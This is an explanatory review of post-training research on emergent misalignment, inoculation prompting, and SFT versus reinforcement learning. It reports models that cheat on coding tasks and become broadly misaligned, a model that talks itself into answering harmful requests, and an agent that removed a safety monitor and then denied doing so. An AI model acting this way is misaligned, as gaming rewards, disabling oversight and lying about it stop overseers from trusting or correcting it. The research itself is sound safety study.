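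One explanation is that the model takes on a different character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models' internal activity before and after this kind of training. The feature that best controlled the effect, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

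This finding leaves open why training changes the model's whole character rather than only how it writes code. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied models trained to give bad medical advice. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The general solution, in which the model is harmful across subjects, was more stable than the narrow one and fitted the training data better for a weight change of the same size. If a base model already represents a malicious character, making that character more likely may be a simpler change than learning to be harmful in only one subject.

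### Inoculation prompting

The security-class control suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. If a dataset contains a behaviour the developer doesn't want, the developer can prompt the model to show that behaviour during training, then leave the prompt out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When the prompt was removed after training, the model used capital letters but still answered in English. A similar prompt reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code.

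This may work because the training loss pushes a token of probability p upward with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the first token of a malicious answer has a probability of 0.1 with an ordinary prompt and 0.8 with one that asks for malice. Asking for malice then reduces the push from 0.9 to 0.2. Because the prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its default character.

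Kutasov and colleagues used the same idea in reverse. They trained the model on examples of very good behaviour that followed a prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour further, presumably because the prompt made good answers less likely, so training on them corrected the model more strongly.

Inoculation also helped in a more realistic setting. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became more broadly misaligned. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. The method limits how far a bad habit spreads but doesn't remove it, and prompts similar to the one used in training may still bring out the unwanted character.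 The developer also has to know what is wrong with the data to write the prompt. Removing the bad examples, when possible, is usually better.

### Persona, reasons or surface patterns

Researchers have at least three explanations for why some behaviours spread and others don't. A model may learn which character it is supposed to be, the reasons for a behaviour, or surface patterns such as wording and format. It could learn more than one of these in the same training run.

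The persona explanation fits both emergent misalignment and the higher rate of misbehaviour when Claude had another name well. OpenAI's experiment with documents is harder for it to explain. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did worse on the multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but on the chat and agent tests it was generally no worse than the model trained on neither kind of document. Perhaps a model can be trained on text about a bad character without adopting that character, whereas the insecure-code examples put the bad behaviour in the assistant's own replies.

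Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation based on reasons. Their best evidence comes from the pair of honeypot datasets in which the assistant always behaved well. Training on the answers with more ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour to 3%, while training on the other answers reduced it only to 15%. But the answers with more reasoning also contained more ethical vocabulary and more deliberation. The model may have learned to write an ethical review before it acts, without learning which considerations should decide the question.

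If the models learned surface patterns, that would explain why training on honeypots didn't improve the audit and why OpenAI's documents affected only similar questions. Betley and colleagues also found signs of this. They trained models to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations, and the models gave misaligned answers mainly when the test question had the same format as the training data. Surface patterns can't easily explain how advice in a chat changed the way Claude used tools.

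Shuffling the explanations could help show whether a model learns from the reasons or only from patterns in the examples. A researcher could train one model on good decisions with the correct reasons and another on the same decisions with reasons taken from other examples. If both improved equally, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement.

The researcher could also change a fact that the reason depends on. Claude accepted the shutdown in the Kyle scenario because the company had approved it. If the emails instead showed that an intruder had forged the approval, a model that had learned the reason should alert the company. All three honeypots measure whether the model avoids a harmful act, so a model that had only become timid could pass them.

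To test the persona explanation, the researcher could give the model another name and check unrelated traits, such as whether it admits an arithmetic mistake. If suppressing one internal feature removed the improvement on all these tests at once, that would be stronger evidence. Reading the model's written reasoning may become less useful for this purpose. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

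### OpenAI's move towards teaching values

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, also argues that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

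OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models learn the five core values in its Model Spec and act on the Spec's principles, and will share the results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

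Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new Spec is still closer to a set of rules than Anthropic's constitution, which puts more emphasis on character. He regrets that OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in training data, because an example in which every value points to the same answer can't show the model which value should prevail when they conflict.

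## When to add or substitute reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs good answers to copy, and these can run out, as they did for Olmo 3 Think. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this problem because the model learns from its own scored attempts.

### What each method needs

In a common version of RL, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers each question several times. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

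Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any pointless remarks in its working. A demonstration, by contrast, gives the model a separate target for each token.

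If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds half the time produces both right and wrong answers in more than 99% of groups of eight, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time does so in only 8%. RL therefore needs some initial success, whereas supervised training can use an answer the model would never have found.

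This also means that a model trained with RL learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection and filters the supervised data to narrow the gap.

RL also needs a checker that is hard to fool. When cheating on programming tasks earned reward, some models learned to cheat and then became more broadly misaligned.

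### The case for "RL generalizes"

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by changing the rules of a task after training. In their card game, the model has to make 24 from the numbers on four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a jack, a 3, a 5 and a 6, the training rule allows 10 + 3 + 5 + 6. Under the new rule that sum comes to 25, so the model has to find another solution, such as 6 × 3 + 11 − 5.

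The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some supervised training and trained it further with either SFT or RL. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

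| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse at all four and RL made it better. But RL's gains in the card game were small, and the model still failed about 85% of the games. The collapse in navigation is also hard to interpret, because a model that keeps answering "northeast" when the only options are "left" and "right" will score close to zero even if it can still work out the right direction.

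The RL set-up had its own advantage because the model could revise an answer after a checker commented on it. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more revisions improved generalisation. They also found that RL needed the initial supervised training to make the format of the answers stable enough to score.

### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had stopped supervised training too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, they tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, all of which reached the correct final answer. They tested the model on other subjects as training went on.

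| Training step | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 28.3 | 36.1 |
| 80 (one pass) | 43.3 | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

At step 20 of SFT, the model's answers to GPQA questions averaged 23,000 tokens, up from 1,000, and it tended to repeat the same unproductive ideas. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 9,000. The model had apparently learned to write at the length of the demonstrations before it learned to use that length well. Anyone who stopped at step 20 would have wrongly concluded that SFT destroys general ability.

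The same schedule did little for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose programming and science scores ended slightly lower than they started. The quality of the solutions also mattered. When Ren and colleagues kept the questions but used human-written solutions, which were often short and missing steps, the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%.

Ren and colleagues' most telling experiment used Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu and colleagues' card game. They trained the model only on long solutions to Countdown puzzles, with all the false starts left in. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long reasoning of this kind. The experiment shows that SFT on a toy task can help with much harder ones, though it doesn't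 directly repeat the earlier test, because Ren and colleagues didn't change the rules of the game after training.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions and for the same number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% on AIME, and the better of two GRPO versions scored 19.7%. SFT also did better on programming and science, while results on general abilities such as instruction following were mixed. The comparison favored SFT, which could copy the reasoning of a larger, fully trained model, while GRPO had to learn by trial and error in 640 updates. They also didn't match the total computation, and they don't claim that SFT is better in general.

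Training on the long demonstrations raised the share of harmful requests that the model fully carried out from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning raised it only to 23.3%. After the long-reasoning training, the model often noted that a request was harmful, then reasoned that it was educational, and answered it. The comparison with GRPO had no safety test, so we can't tell whether RL would have avoided this.

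### Matching the amount of data

Models usually learn from more answers per problem in RL than in SFT. A model that makes eight attempts at each problem learns from eight different solutions, whereas a typical supervised dataset contains one. To control for this difference, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, then built several supervised datasets from the same problems and tested every model on 12 sets of questions outside mathematics.

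| Training | Number of solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| RL | about 139,000 attempts | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

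With enough data from the right source, SFT caught up with RL. The last model leads RL by only 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, and each result comes from a single training run, so it isn't fair to conclude more than that SFT did as well as RL. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

A bigger qualification is that the solutions that worked came mostly from the model that RL had already trained. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT was still seven points behind. So the experiment shows that a fresh copy of the base model can learn from RL's results by imitation, but someone has to run the RL first.

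About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, but adding them still helped. Hou and colleagues had two models grade these solutions, and the models rated all or most of the steps correct in 82% to 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 of the solutions that had wrong answers with correct ones made no real difference.

Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets helped because they contained more unusual methods. They had a model label the method in each solution and found 138 methods, including parity arguments and generating functions. Counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times, a dataset with one solution per problem covered 101 of them, and a dataset with eight per problem covered 132. Models trained on solutions without the rarest methods used those methods less on the MMLU-Pro test and got fewer answers right with them (40 compared with 108).

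In this study, more passes over fewer solutions didn't work as well. That seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that eight passes over 2,560 problems beat one pass over 20,480. The solutions they used were long and came from a different model, so one pass may not have been enough to learn the style. Solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model are already close to the model's own style, so repeating them probably adds less than new ones would.

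### Evidence that RL changes less

Two other studies from 2026 found a clearer advantage for RL. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues trained the same base models separately with SFT and RL on the same mathematics data. Qwen2.5-7B became about equally good at mathematics with either method. But its score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT and only to 76.1% after RL.

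Shi and colleagues then compared the models' internal features using a sparse crosscoder, which extends a sparse autoencoder so that several models share one set of features. SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, which then stabilised, while RL made smaller changes throughout training. They also identified a small set of features that were more active when the RL model got a question right and the base model got it wrong. Disabling these features made the RL models worse across tasks, and strengthening them made the base models better.

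These features may not have much to do with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing among five options, and 50.5% after RL. Features that help a model give its answer in the expected form would also be useful in every subject.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why SFT can cause forgetting even if every demonstration is correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model answers questions with "yes", "yep", "no" or "nope", whichever has the highest score. On an old question where the answer is no, "yes" and "yep" score 1.0 and "no" and "nope" score 1.4. A new teacher always writes "yes" rather than "yep", but uses "no" and "nope" equally often. Copying this teacher might raise "yes" by 0.6 and lower "yep" by 0.6, and some of that change can carry over to old questions. If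 all of it does, "yes" now scores 1.6 and the model gets the old question wrong. RL gives "yes" and "yep" the same reward, so the reward doesn't push their scores apart.

The proof covers a simple linear classifier that starts with no preference between wordings and is trained with exact gradients instead of sampled attempts. Under those conditions, RL keeps perfect accuracy on the old task and SFT doesn't. But language models already prefer some wordings to others. In Liang and colleagues' formula, the update to a correct word is proportional to its current probability, so RL would strengthen any existing preference. The result is best read as one way forgetting can happen, which may not be the main one in large models.

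### What explains the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the SFT training data. SFT did badly with short answers and with a modest number of solutions from an unfamiliar model, but well with long, checked reasoning repeated many times and with solutions from a close relative of the model being trained. The slogan "SFT memorizes" describes the results on the first kind of dataset fairly well, but memorization isn't an inevitable result of the loss function.

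The studies also measure different things. Shi and colleagues' largest gaps are in abilities that the base model had and SFT damaged, while Ren and colleagues mainly measure gains over a base model. RL can be better than SFT at preserving old abilities without being better at producing new ones.

Some of the gaps may come from answer format. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the model tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer that the software could read. Without MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+, the average gap between this model and the RL model would shrink from 8.9 points to 3.0.

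Even the untuned models' scores depend heavily on who tested them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro in Hou and colleagues' tests and 34.8% in Ren and colleagues'. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, in Shi and colleagues' tests and 70.8% in Ren and colleagues'. RL raised Shi and colleagues' figure to 77.0%, only 6.2 points above the score Ren and colleagues measured without it. RL probably did teach these models something, but part of the gain credited to it is elicitation that a better prompt could have achieved.

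### Learning from a teacher on the model's own text

Dynamic Fine-Tuning borrows a weighting from RL but still trains on text that someone else wrote. On-policy distillation does the opposite. It keeps the teacher but trains on the student's own text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher, usually a stronger model, gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Each token then gets the score

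log p_teacher − log p_student

Suppose the student translates "the small dog" as "Le petit chat", which means "the small cat". With invented probabilities, the scores would be:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| petit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| chat | 0.4 | 0.01 | −3.69 |

An RL checker would only mark the whole answer wrong. The teacher's scores show that the mistake is in the last word. Ordinary SFT would also supply the right word, but it would train the student on "Le petit chien" whether or not the student would have written anything like it.

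Hou and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as a way to reduce the forgetting that SFT causes while using less data and computation than RL. It should cause less forgetting because the training text is already likely under the student model, so most tokens need only small corrections. Liang and colleagues cite a similar explanation for RL, which is that training on the model's own attempts tends to find the solution to a new task that is closest to the starting model.

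But a teacher with strong habits can still pass them on. If the teacher gives "yep" a very low probability, a student that writes "yep" gets a bad score for a correct answer, and the style problem returns.

Self-distillation avoids most of this by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as a worked solution or comments on a failed attempt, and the student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without it. Anthropic used a related method for its training data on ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote the answers with its constitution in context and was then trained on them without it. Self-distillation can only teach what the model can already do with the extra information, so if the model can't follow the worked solution, its predictions won't be worth copying.

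### How developers combine the stages

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using RL without any supervised stage. It started from a base model and rewarded correct answers in a set format, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. But the reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable solutions, then applied RL, a second round of SFT, and more RL. The first round of SFT made the output usable, RL led the model to better solutions, and the second round of SFT trained on those solutions together with examples of writing and other general tasks.

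DeepSeek also compared RL with SFT on a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale RL and 72.6% after SFT on R1's examples. For a developer with a small model and access to a much better one, imitating the better model was more effective and took less compute.

The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3 at every stage of training, so the model is a good case for seeing what each stage contributes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL prompts for the later stages of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Another version went straight from the base model to RL. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

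| Stage | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.2 | 83.9 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| RL | 72.5 | 89.0 |
| Longer RL | 78.1 | 93.8 |

The supervised stage had already produced a strong model. Preference tuning then improved its mathematics more than the first round of RL did. The model's IFEval score fell after preference tuning, but RL raised it above its earlier level. That gain isn't surprising, because a program can reward the model for following instructions of this kind. It may not fully carry over to the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench.

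On AIME's 30 problems, the first round of RL added about half a solved problem on average, while the model trained with longer RL solved about three and a half more than the SFT model. The gain from longer RL is more interesting because anyone who had compared only the DPO model with the first RL model might have decided that RL wasn't worth the expense.

The table can't show what another method would have achieved with the same computation, but more SFT was not a promising alternative. Continued supervised training on Qwen3 32B's solutions made Olmo worse, though the same solutions were useful in preference tuning, where the team paired them with answers from a much weaker model.

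The 2026 recipes that follow MiMo-V2-Flash train specialist models, each in one area such as mathematics, programming or using tools, and combine them into a single student model by on-policy distillation. The student answers a mixture of requests from these areas, and the specialist for each request's area scores the student's tokens.

Separate training runs keep a gain in programming from weakening another skill, and let each team use its own checker and schedule. The specialists also share a starting point with the student, so the student's text should be familiar to them. Hou and colleagues' results fit this recipe well, even though they used ordinary SFT. Copying a related model trained with RL preserved nearly all of RL's gain, but copying an unrelated model didn't. The recipe requires several RL runs instead of one, plus a final stage in which the student may not match every specialist.

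### Choosing a method

SFT is the obvious choice for teaching new facts, a house style or a fixed output format. RL can't reward the model for a new fact, such as a part code, that it never guesses, and few programs can judge tone. If people can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't write an ideal answer, preference tuning makes more sense than SFT or RL with an automatic checker. Another option is RL with a reward model trained on people's judgements, as in InstructGPT, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

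For tasks with a reliable checker, the developer can sample eight answers to each of a few hundred problems before deciding whether to use RL. If most problems get both right and wrong answers, RL can learn from the difference. If nearly all the answers are wrong, the model needs demonstrations or easier problems first, and if nearly all are right, it needs harder problems. Formatting errors call for a better prompt or a small supervised set instead of RL.

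If a stronger model is available, SFT is usually the better first step, particularly for a small model. On-policy distillation is worth the extra trouble when losing old abilities would be a serious problem and the developer can get the teacher's token probabilities, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide. RL becomes more attractive once better demonstrations are unavailable or have stopped helping, and the developer can pay for the many attempts it requires.

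For a developer who plans to use both supervised fine-tuning and RL, a short RL run from each of two or three supervised checkpoints is a better guide to which one to use than their scores before RL. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that such scores can be poor predictors of how much a model will gain from RL.
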